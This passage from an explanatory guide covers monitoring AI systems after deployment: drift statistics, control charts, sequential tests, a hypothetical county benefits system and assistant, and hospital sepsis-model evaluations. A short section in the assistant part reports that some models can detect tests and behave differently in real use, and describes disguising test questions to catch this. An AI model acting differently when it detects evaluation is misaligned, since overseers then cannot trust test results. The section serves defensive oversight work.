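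Someone should also check the published figures. Essex Police's website reports four false alerts among "more than 108,000 faces", while the force's equality assessment gives about 2.6 million faces for the same 76 deployments. The website also equates a risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one false alert per 57,000 faces, although 0.2% is one in 500. The force attributes all four false alerts on the website to poor-quality images, but its assessment describes one of those images as of reasonable quality. These look like careless mistakes, and the correct figures are mostly better for the force, but the errors give critics a reason to doubt its other figures. In research that the ICO cites in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), people named accuracy more often than any other factor as important in regulating police facial recognition.

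When two reports conflict, the institution should first check whether they tested the same version, at the same threshold, in similar conditions. It should then ask both teams for their estimates and confidence intervals, since two verdicts can differ even when the intervals overlap. If the conflict remains, a statistician who worked on neither study can analyse both datasets by the same method, with one rate per volunteer. This should take days rather than months if the contracts give the institution the data.

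If the answer is still unclear, the institution has to decide what to do while it waits for a better test. Essex was right to pause, because a pause is much easier to reverse than a wrongful stop. Where pausing would put people at risk, the institution could keep the system running for only the most serious cases. The next test should use the updated software, the institution's own cameras and watchlist photographs as old as the real ones. Both teams should agree in advance on the largest acceptable gap.

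## Monitoring the system between evaluations

Essex Police reviews its facial recognition alerts every quarter, but those reviews can't show which people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. The easiest things to monitor are those a system already records, which rarely include its own misses. The county is in a better position because its caseworkers can check any benefits application, including those the system recommended approving. If the system meets its acceptance criteria and stays in use, the county has to decide what to measure, how large a change should raise an alarm, and who will act on it.

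### NIST's six categories

There is no accepted standard for monitoring AI systems between evaluations. The closest thing to an overview is AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, although these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. This is a good way to learn what practitioners worry about, but it can't show how common each problem is or which monitoring methods work.

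The table below lists the six resulting categories, with invented measures for the county's benefits system and for a generative assistant that answers applicants' questions about the benefit rules.

| Category | Question | Benefits system | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of recommendations that are wrong | Share of answers that misstate a rule |
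| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Applications with missing income data | Failed or very slow replies |
| Human factors | Do people understand it and use it well? | Share of recommendations that caseworkers overturn | Applicants who phone with the same question afterwards |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Near-identical applications that vary one detail | Attempts to extract other people's data |
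| Compliance | Does it follow the law and other rules? | Refusal letters without appeal information | Answers without a notice that AI wrote them |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Eligible residents who never apply | Applications from people with limited English |

Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for action and good labelled data. Many did not know what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, calls AI monitoring "vast and fragmented".

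A county that can't track all twelve measures could start with four for the benefits system: the error rate on a random sample, the share of applications it recommends refusing, the share of recommendations that caseworkers overturn, and the share of applications with missing data. Only the first requires much labour. For the assistant, the minimum might be the error rate on a random sample of answers, results on a fixed set of questions, complaints, and the share of questions it declines to answer. The last measure matters because an assistant could have a low error rate only because it declines many questions.

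### Recording a baseline and keeping logs

The baseline comes from the evaluation. Suppose the evaluation found that the system wrongly recommended refusing 3% of eligible applicants and approving 13% of ineligible ones. If 80% of applicants were eligible, the overall error rate was 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%. The county should record these figures along with the system's version, its operating threshold, the mix of applicants, and the instructions caseworkers followed when they decided the labels. If later labellers follow different instructions, the measured error rate may change even though the system has not.

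A baseline is also an estimate. With 1,500 cases, the true error rate could easily be a percentage point higher or lower than the measured one. The county could refine the figure with data from its first ten weeks of monitoring, but if the system got worse during those weeks, the new baseline would hide the decline. The county should therefore keep the original figure on file and have the director of benefits approve any change.

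For every case, the log must include the input, score, version and time, which the county's contract already requires the supplier to keep. The county must add the caseworker's decision and any reason for overturning the recommendation. For the assistant, the log must also include the instructions given to the model, the documents the search returned and any filter that changed the answer. These records are often stored in different companies' systems, so someone should check each month that staff can still match them for a few real cases.

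### What input data can and cannot show

The county can compare incoming applications with the baseline without any labels. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable such as age into bands and adds up this quantity for all of them:

(share now − share at baseline) × ln(share now ÷ share at baseline)

Suppose applicants under 30 rise from 20% to 30% of the total, those aged 30 to 54 fall from 50% to 45%, and older applicants fall from 30% to 25%. The PSI is then about 0.055, which is below the 0.1 level above which analysts often start to investigate.

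That rule is unreliable with few cases. If nothing has changed and the analyst sorts 100 applications into ten bands, chance alone will push the index above 0.1 roughly 35% of the time. With 200 applications, this falls to about 2%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring cycles, also found frequent false alarms below about 200 samples. A standard correction for running many tests reduced the false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift.

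Even a real change in the inputs may be harmless. If the share of applicants who need an interpreter doubles, but the system is wrong equally often with and without one, the error rate stays the same. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tested a small image classifier on handwritten digits altered in several ways. Shifting the digits raised the error rate most, although it was arguably the mildest change to a human eye.

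The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the state raises the income limit for a benefit from $2,000 to $2,200 a month and nobody updates the system. If 4% of applicants earn between the two limits and are otherwise eligible, the system will wrongly recommend refusing them. The error rate could rise from 5% to 9% while the applications look the same as before. When *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated this kind of drift, none of the label-free measures changed.

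Input monitoring is still worth doing because it takes little effort and finds broken data feeds quickly. If the share of applications with no income figure jumps from 1% to 20% overnight, the county should call the supplier without waiting for labels.

### Drawing a random sample for labelling

To learn the error rate, the county needs labels for a random sample of all recommendations, approvals as well as refusals. Appeals are no substitute, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and people who are wrongly approved have no reason to. A computer should draw the sample so that nobody can leave out the difficult files. As in the original evaluation, the caseworker who labels each file should not see the system's recommendation.

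The way caseworkers label files can also change over time. To check for this, the county could add ten unmarked files from the evaluation, with settled labels, to the files they review each week. If caseworkers start to disagree with the settled labels, a rise in the measured error rate may come from a change in their labelling rather than in the system.

Labelling 200 files a week, at 20 minutes each, takes about 67 hours, or nearly two full-time staff. Labelling 200 a month would take about a quarter of the staff time, but the waiting times below would then be in months instead of weeks.

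### A control chart for the error rate

Factories have long used control charts to tell a real change in quality from ordinary variation. The analyst plots each week's error rate and draws limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline. *P Chart*, a statistics guide, gives the formula for a proportion *p* and a sample of *n* cases:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a baseline error rate of 5% and 200 labels a week, one standard deviation is about 1.54 percentage points, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the baseline, is about 9.6%. The alarm goes off at 20 errors in a week (10%), because 19 (9.5%) is still under the limit.

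The formula treats the weekly rate as if it followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true for rare errors. The exact binomial distribution gives these results:

| True error rate | Chance of 20 or more errors in a week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.27% | 375 weeks |
| 6% | 1.8% | 56 weeks |
| 8% | 17.9% | 5.6 weeks |
| 10% | 53% | 1.9 weeks |

A bell curve would give a 0.135% chance of a false alarm each week, about half the true figure. The true figure still means only one false alarm in seven years. The second row shows why the baseline matters. If the true rate was 6% all along and the evaluation happened to measure 5%, the county would get an alarm about once a year even though nothing had changed.

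The chart is slow to detect a moderate rise in the error rate. If the rate rises to 8%, there is about a 9% chance of no alarm in the first 12 weeks. If the county handles 800 applications a week, that would mean about 290 extra wrong recommendations over those 12 weeks.

The lower limit, about 0.4%, is also useful because a week with no errors falls below it. At a true error rate of 5%, such a week would happen about once in 28,000 weeks, so a likelier explanation is that the labellers have begun to see the system's answers and copy them.

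Charting each group separately requires more data. If 15% of applicants need an interpreter, a random sample of 200 will include about 30 of them. With 30 cases, the alarm goes off at six errors. If the group's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the average wait for an alarm is about 34 weeks. Drawing 100 cases with an interpreter and 100 without shortens the wait to about ten weeks, but the county then has to weight the two groups by their actual shares of applicants to get the overall error rate.

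Each additional chart adds false alarms, just as multiple comparisons do in an evaluation. With 20 independent charts, the county would get a false alarm about every 19 weeks, so only a few charts should require a response.

### Catching a smaller change sooner

The control chart looks at each week alone, so five slightly bad weeks in a row count for nothing. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that such charts detect large shifts quickly but that small ones matter too. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several weeks. For the county it could work like this:

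new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's errors − 13)

Thirteen is halfway between the 10 errors the county expects at a 5% error rate and the 16 it would expect at 8%. The total stays near zero while the system performs as before and climbs if the system gets worse. Suppose the alarm goes off when the total reaches 9.

| Week | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 |
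| 3 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 10: alarm |

No week reached 20 errors, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. This CUSUM takes an average of 3.7 weeks to detect a rise to 8%, by exact calculation, compared with 5.6 for the control chart. It also gives fewer false alarms, about one in 500 weeks. Either chart will detect a sudden collapse at once. Both use the same labels, so the county can run them together.

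*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual settings as an allowance of half a standard deviation above the normal level and an alarm at four standard deviations. The county uses an allowance of 3 errors, about one standard deviation, and an alarm at about three standard deviations. A smaller allowance would be better for detecting smaller changes.

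Raising the alarm threshold can prevent many false alarms while missing only a few more real shifts. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness auditing tool for clinical risk models, ran 48 simulations with a known shift in each. With the threshold at four standard deviations, the chart detected 41 of the shifts and gave 59 false alarms. At eight, it detected 38 and gave 11. An office that has to investigate every alarm would probably prefer the higher threshold. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used the same kind of chart for separate groups of patients and found few false alarms and short detection delays in simulation.

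### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the analyst decides in advance when to look. A manager who checks a dashboard every morning and reacts to the first "significant" result has a far greater than 5% chance of a false alarm over a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated data whose true average never changed. An ordinary confidence bound set to be wrong 10% of the time stayed within that rate when they checked it once, but its cumulative error rate soon passed 10% when they kept checking.

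Their alternative is a confidence bound that holds at every moment simultaneously. The institution calculates an upper bound on the baseline error rate and updates a lower bound on the current rate as labels arrive. The alarm goes off when

lower bound on current rate > upper bound on baseline rate + tolerance

The tolerance is the largest increase the institution will ignore. If the current rate rises by no more than this, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a figure chosen beforehand, such as 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. The method requires no assumptions about how the data drift.

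This guarantee makes the test slower. Suppose the county's upper bound on its baseline is 6% and its tolerance is one point, so the test signals only when the lower bound on the current rate passes 7%. If the true rate is 8%, that would take about 2,000 labels, or ten weeks, with an ordinary confidence bound, and more with an always-valid one. The charts are therefore better for prompting an investigation, and the sequential test is better when the county needs strong evidence, for example to claim a remedy from the supplier.

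A long good record can also hide a recent rise in errors, because the version of the test for drifting data tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. After two years at 5%, the error rate would have to stay at 8% for a whole year before the average reached 6%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. If the test's error level is set at 5%, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps apart on average.

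In practice, false alarms can be much rarer than the guarantee requires. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applied a restarting method to models that predict which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. In simulations of 12 years of monthly checks with no change in the relationship being monitored, only 6% to 7% of runs raised an alarm.

Xu's main contribution is to separate changes in the overall level of early repayments from changes in how well the model ranks borrowers. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so early repayments can exceed the forecast even if the model still ranks borrowers as well as before. The ranking test therefore takes each month's total as given and depends only on which loans borrowers repaid early. It found a weaker link between scores and repayments in April 2018 for a model left unchanged from 2015, and a stronger link in August 2019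 for a model retrained every year. A separate test for the overall level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. An error in the level may need only a simple adjustment, but a weaker link calls for a review of the model.

The county faces a similar problem. If the share of applicants who are eligible falls from 80% to 70%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6%, even though the system still makes mistakes on 3% of eligible applicants and 13% of ineligible ones. Charting those two rates separately would show that the rise came from a change in the mix of applicants rather than a change in the system.

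### Late labels and altered outcomes

A caseworker can label an application within days, but evidence of fraud may take months to appear. Easy cases also tend to get labels sooner. If simple files get a label in one week and complicated ones in six, the error rate for the most recent weeks will always look lower than it is. The county should plot errors by the week of the recommendation, and leave a week off the chart until nearly the whole sample has labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can handle labels that arrive late in batches, but like any test, it can't raise an alarm about errors that nobody has found yet.

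In the meantime, staff can watch substitutes for the error rate, such as the share of recommendations that caseworkers overturn. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that checking such measures repeatedly produces more false alarms than checking once. Before relying on a substitute, the county should check in old records whether it moved when the error rate did, because caseworkers who are used to agreeing with the system may overturn very few recommendations even if its errors double.

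Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. In the invented hospital from the first section, the system raised 490 alerts a year at a threshold of 70, 300 of them for patients who would have deteriorated without help. If nurses respond so well that 100 of those 300 patients stay stable, the alerts for those 100 will look like false alarms.

| | Without the nurses' response | As the records show it |
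|---|---|---|
| Alerted patients who deteriorated | 300 | 200 |
| Patients who deteriorated with no alert | 200 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 61% | 41% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 50% |

The system looks worse when the nurses do better. If the supplier retrains the model on these records, the retrained model may rate patients like those 100 as safe. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites the argument that a useful model should change the world it predicts, so a shift in the data can be a sign of success.

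A hospital can rarely justify withholding alerts to see what happens, but it could ask two doctors to read the notes written before each alert and judge whether the patient was already getting worse. Their judgement is less certain than a real outcome, but the nurses' response to the alert can't affect it. The county's task is easier, because a recommendation to refuse someone doesn't change whether that person was eligible on the day they applied.

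### Monitoring a generative assistant

The company behind an assistant's language model may change the model without telling the county. As with the benefits system, the county can detect many such changes by sending in the same cases repeatedly, but it has to ask each question several times each time it runs the test because the answers vary.

For example, the county could choose 100 questions that the assistant answers correctly at least 95% of the time, and ask each one five times a week. The assistant would then get a given question wrong three or more times out of five in about 0.1% of weeks. If the alarm requires two such questions in the same week, there should be a false alarm about once in three years. The county should keep the questions secret, so that nobody can tune the assistant to them, and update the correct answers when the rules change.

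A fixed set of test questions detects changes but doesn't measure how well the assistant serves the public, whose questions are longer, vaguer and different every month. To measure that, staff still have to label a random sample of real answers. Labeling is expensive, so many institutions will want a second AI model to grade the answers.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, show how to use such grades without trusting them. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

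estimated error rate = AI grader's rate on unlabelled answers + (true rate − AI grader's rate) on labelled answers

Suppose the AI grader marks 9% of 2,000 answers as wrong. Staff label another 200 random answers and find 6% wrong, while the grader marks 10% of the same 200 as wrong. The grader overstates the error rate by four percentage points on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 5%. The correction works even with a poor grader, though the grader then adds little information beyond the staff labels.

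In their main language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues began giving a model harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. A sequential test with one true label per step raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding 15 AI-graded answers per step brought the alarm forward to about step 500, and using the best of five graders brought it forward to about step 450. The gains are useful but modest, and the tests generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than most institutions would want.

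Other methods, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), try to do without true labels. Zhang and colleagues object that the guarantees of such methods rest on assumptions about the model that are hard to check. In their image test, one label-free method never raised an alarm, although the error rate had passed the limit. The county should therefore still collect some human labels every week. It should also keep the grader on the same version, because an update to the grader can look like a change in the assistant.

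Rao and colleagues cite research that found some models can detect when they are being tested, and warn that such models may behave differently in real use. They list the detection of deceptive behaviour as an unsolved problem. This problem matters little for the benefits system, which only turns an application into a score, although a supplier could still treat a test account differently.

The county can make its test questions hard for the assistant to recognise by sending them through the public web page, at ordinary times and with ordinary spelling mistakes. It can also repeat 100 real questions that staff have already labelled as part of the test set. If the same version of the assistant now answers them much better than it did for the public, the county has reason to distrust its other test results.

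### Who receives an alarm and who may suspend the system

One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The county should answer this before it starts monitoring. If an alarm goes only to the team running the system, the team can easily explain it away, so the alarm should also go to the director of benefits and to someone outside the department, such as the internal auditor. The county should also tell the supplier, but the supplier should have no say in whether the county pauses the system.

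| Time after the alarm | Action | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Check for a new version, a broken data feed or a change of labellers | Monitoring analyst |
| 2 working days | Have a second caseworker relabel the errors, and see whether they share an office, group or type of income | Monitoring analyst and a senior caseworker |
| 5 working days | Label 400 more applications from the same weeks | Four caseworkers from other teams |
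| 6 working days | Decide in writing whether to continue, restrict or suspend | Director of benefits |
| At any time | Switch off refusal recommendations for up to 10 working days if people may be suffering serious harm | Duty manager |

The extra sample helps because one alarm is weak evidence of the true error rate. Among 400 applications, the county would expect about 20 errors if the rate is still 5%, and about 32 if it has risen to 8%. The county should not add the alarming week's cases to the new sample, because it chose that week for having so many errors.

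A statistical alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that detecting drift often reveals very little about how the system is changing, and that better performance after a response to drift doesn't prove the alarm was right. A model retrained on newer data might have improved anyway. To find the cause, the analyst has to read the files. If 12 of the 20 errors involve self-employed applicants and began the week a tax form changed, the county has a specific problem to fix.

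The duty manager needs the power to suspend the system because the director may be away, and because a short pause does much less harm than a week of wrongful refusals. Restarting it should be harder: as with a restriction after a bad evaluation, an official outside the department should agree to it in writing, based on new evidence. Caseworkers must also be able to work without the system. The county could switch it off for one planned day every six months to find out how many applications they can handle and whether newer staff know how to decide a case.

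## What hospitals have found by checking clinical AI in use

Hospitals have published more measurements of AI systems in use than most other institutions. They keep detailed records, often learn within days whether a prediction was right, and employ researchers who want to publish. The best-documented case is a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment.

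### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of patient records software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they called the model's first independent validation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, they reviewed about 38,500 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

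Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and other reports involving the company.

At Michigan's threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. Those rates imply about 840 correct flags and 6,100 wrong ones, so about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

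Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. A hospital comparing its own result with a supplier's therefore has to check first that both defined a case the same way.

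Tests elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model used antibiotics as an input, which was likely a weakness. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score may give staff no new information.

### The second version

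Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. After each health system switched, the old version kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones.

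To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each threshold so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
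| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its flags were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

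At Michigan, the old version of the model found 33% of sepsis cases in the earlier study, and the new version found 60% in the later one. Both versions wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. The share of flags that were right rose only from about 12% to 13%, because sepsis was less common among the patients in the later study. The two studies selected patients differently, so the comparison is rough.

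The 60% figure also leaves out some of the sickest patients. Epic considers scores in the first hour unreliable until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model found from 60% to 42%. Staff may well have noticed these patients without help, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients get a useful warning should use the lower figure.

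The label also depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another fluid. An alert can prompt those orders and so appear correct. The sepsis rate stayed about the same after the switch, which is reassuring, but the old version had already been sending alerts, so the earlier rate may have had the same problem. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

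Even so, the case for replacing the old version is strong, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released the new one.

### A silent test at Mass General Brigham

Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system with nine hospitals, tested the new version before staff could see its scores, so that alerts could not influence the labels. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The team trained the model on about 250,000 local visits from 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The team then compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 visits.

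| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC, all visits | AUC, patients admitted from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The choice of sepsis definition more than doubled the number of cases and changed the AUC by up to 0.09. The choice of patients mattered even more, because about 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis under Sepsis-3. It's easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a high fever, and each such pair raises the AUC. The model performed much worse among patients who were admitted. The mix of patients may also explain part of the difference between Wong and colleagues' four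 sites, since the two with the highest AUCs had a median visit of only about five hours.

The team checked its data queries and sepsis definitions against 35 randomly chosen patient records. Even if all 35 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 8%, which is large compared with the 1% to 3% of visits that involve sepsis. The weekly AUC showed no drift, but a test of less than six months can't reveal much about a model that a hospital may use for years.

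The cost of a test like this is mostly staff time. In a hypothetical case, an analyst might spend 320 hours matching the model's inputs to local records and writing the queries. Two doctors might each review 200 records at 15 minutes per record, for a total of 100 hours, and a statistician might need 80 hours. At $100 an hour, those 500 hours would cost $50,000. Repeating the analysis is cheaper because the queries already exist. At 40 hours a quarter, it would cost $16,000 a year.

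### How clinical models change over time

The largest study of declining performance concerns a score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calculates for more than 5 million patients. It predicts who will go into hospital or die within 90 days, and the department treats the top 10% as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the original formula, trained on 2016 data, to each December's patients from 2016 to 2020. The share of high-risk patients who did go into hospital or die fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the rise in the false positive rate added 18,288 false positives to a total already above 450,000.

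They link the decline to the pandemic, but their yearly figures suggest a more specific explanation.

| Scores from December | Patients who went into hospital or died | Share of those whom the score had flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 19% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14% |

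The score was almost as good at picking out the right patients in 2020 as in 2016. But fewer patients went into hospital or died in 2020, while the department's rule still flagged 10% of everyone. Even if the score had found exactly the same share of cases in both years, the share of correct flags would have dropped to about 14.4%. This fits Kolla and colleagues' finding that the decline was no smaller when they retrained the model without 19 inputs that had changed a lot, such as office visits and telehealth use.

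The timing also makes it doubtful that the pandemic was the whole cause. The biggest drop came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The outcomes for the 2019 scores cover the 90 days up to March 2020, most of which came before the pandemic took hold in the United States. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so neither of their two shorter comparisons covered this drop.

Comparing the average predicted risk with the share of patients who went into hospital or died would have revealed the problem. The two figures matched in 2016, but in 2020 the predicted risk was 3.7% and the actual share was only 3.0%, so the model was overestimating risk by about a quarter. Repeating this comparison every three months takes very little work, and it would show the hospital that the predicted risks need adjusting even though the ranking is still sound.

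*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows the same distinction. It used past records to simulate six years of predictions about which emergency patients would need a bed. A model trained on 2016 and 2017 data had an average AUC of 0.875 from 2018 to 2023, slightly better than in training. But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from almost zero to more than seven, and performance was worst between 2020 and 2022. A manager watching only the AUC would have missed the error in bed numbers. Retraining every six months raised the AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

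Some models lose little accuracy as they age. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients admitted to intensive care in Hong Kong in 2018. A model trained on 2008 data predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. The best model, trained on 2013 data, had an AUC of 0.881. These models were never in use, so doctors could not act on their predictions and change the outcomes.

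A stable average can hide changes for particular groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predict complications after surgery at VA hospitals, checking results by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023 across 1.7 million operations. The gaps between groups changed over time, and updating the models sometimes narrowed them and sometimes widened them. A hospital that retrains a model should therefore compare groups again before relying on the new version.

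Changes in hospital routine can also affect a model. *Validation is not enough* distinguishes these changes, which include when staff record data and what an entry means, from changes in the patients. For example, if a hospital's laboratory began returning blood counts an hour later, more patients would lack a reliable early score from the new Epic model, even though neither the patients nor the software had changed.

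### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. The university reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had more money or built their own models were more likely to test.

By 2024, the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, according to Chang and colleagues. Testing varied widely between hospitals.

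| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the leading records supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another records supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

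The share of independent hospitals that tested accuracy did not rise between 2023 (44%) and 2024 (41%). Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many of the three checks each hospital did for most or all of its models. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47% did all three and 33% did none.

Money is one reason, and the small number of cases is another. The two critical access hospitals in Mass General Brigham's test together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, too few for a precise estimate, let alone a comparison between groups. Small hospitals need to pool their results, which is easier for those that belong to a hospital system.

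Even at hospitals that test their AI models, it may be unclear who is responsible for evaluating them. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one person or body accountable for this, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers can catch more problems than one, but each may assume that another has read the monthly report.

### Note-writing tools

Hospitals are adopting generative AI faster than they adopted predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 32% in 2024. The 2024 survey counted only tools built into the patient record, and the 2025 figure for those tools is 61%. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note.

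Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did not consistently do any of the three checks on their predictive models were already using generative AI in 2024. Richwine and colleagues give no testing rates for 2025. The studies they cite on note-writing tools look at doctors' time, workload and burnout. Those benefits are worth measuring, but a tool that saves doctors time can still leave important information, such as an allergy, out of the record.

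A hospital can check accuracy by having clinicians compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings. If they found no serious errors in 300 notes, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. They should also check the drafts, because the difference in errors shows how many mistakes doctors correct before signing. The hospital would need to keep some recordings, with patients' permission, long enough to review them.

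Note-writing tools can also affect other models' scores. The new Epic sepsis model uses diagnoses as one of its inputs. If drafted notes led doctors to record more diagnoses, sepsis scores could change even if patients' health did not. A hospital should therefore monitor the scores of its predictive models while it introduces a note-writing tool.

### Guidance from the accreditor and the regulator

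The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes clinicians and industry. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

Its advice on monitoring is sensible. Hospitals should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and settle in the contract who will do the monitoring. Suppliers should tell whoever is responsible for monitoring about updates, because an update may require an unplanned check. Hospitals should also treat harm and near misses involving AI like other patient safety events, and report them confidentially to an independent organisation so that others can learn from them. For example,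 a hospital that found its sepsis alerts had doubled after an update could warn others with the same software.

But the guidance sets no sample size, error limit or interval between checks, which are the details an independent hospital without a data analyst most needs. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that the guidance leaves many details to hospitals, and that in the United States it is unclear who must validate the models and who pays when something goes wrong.

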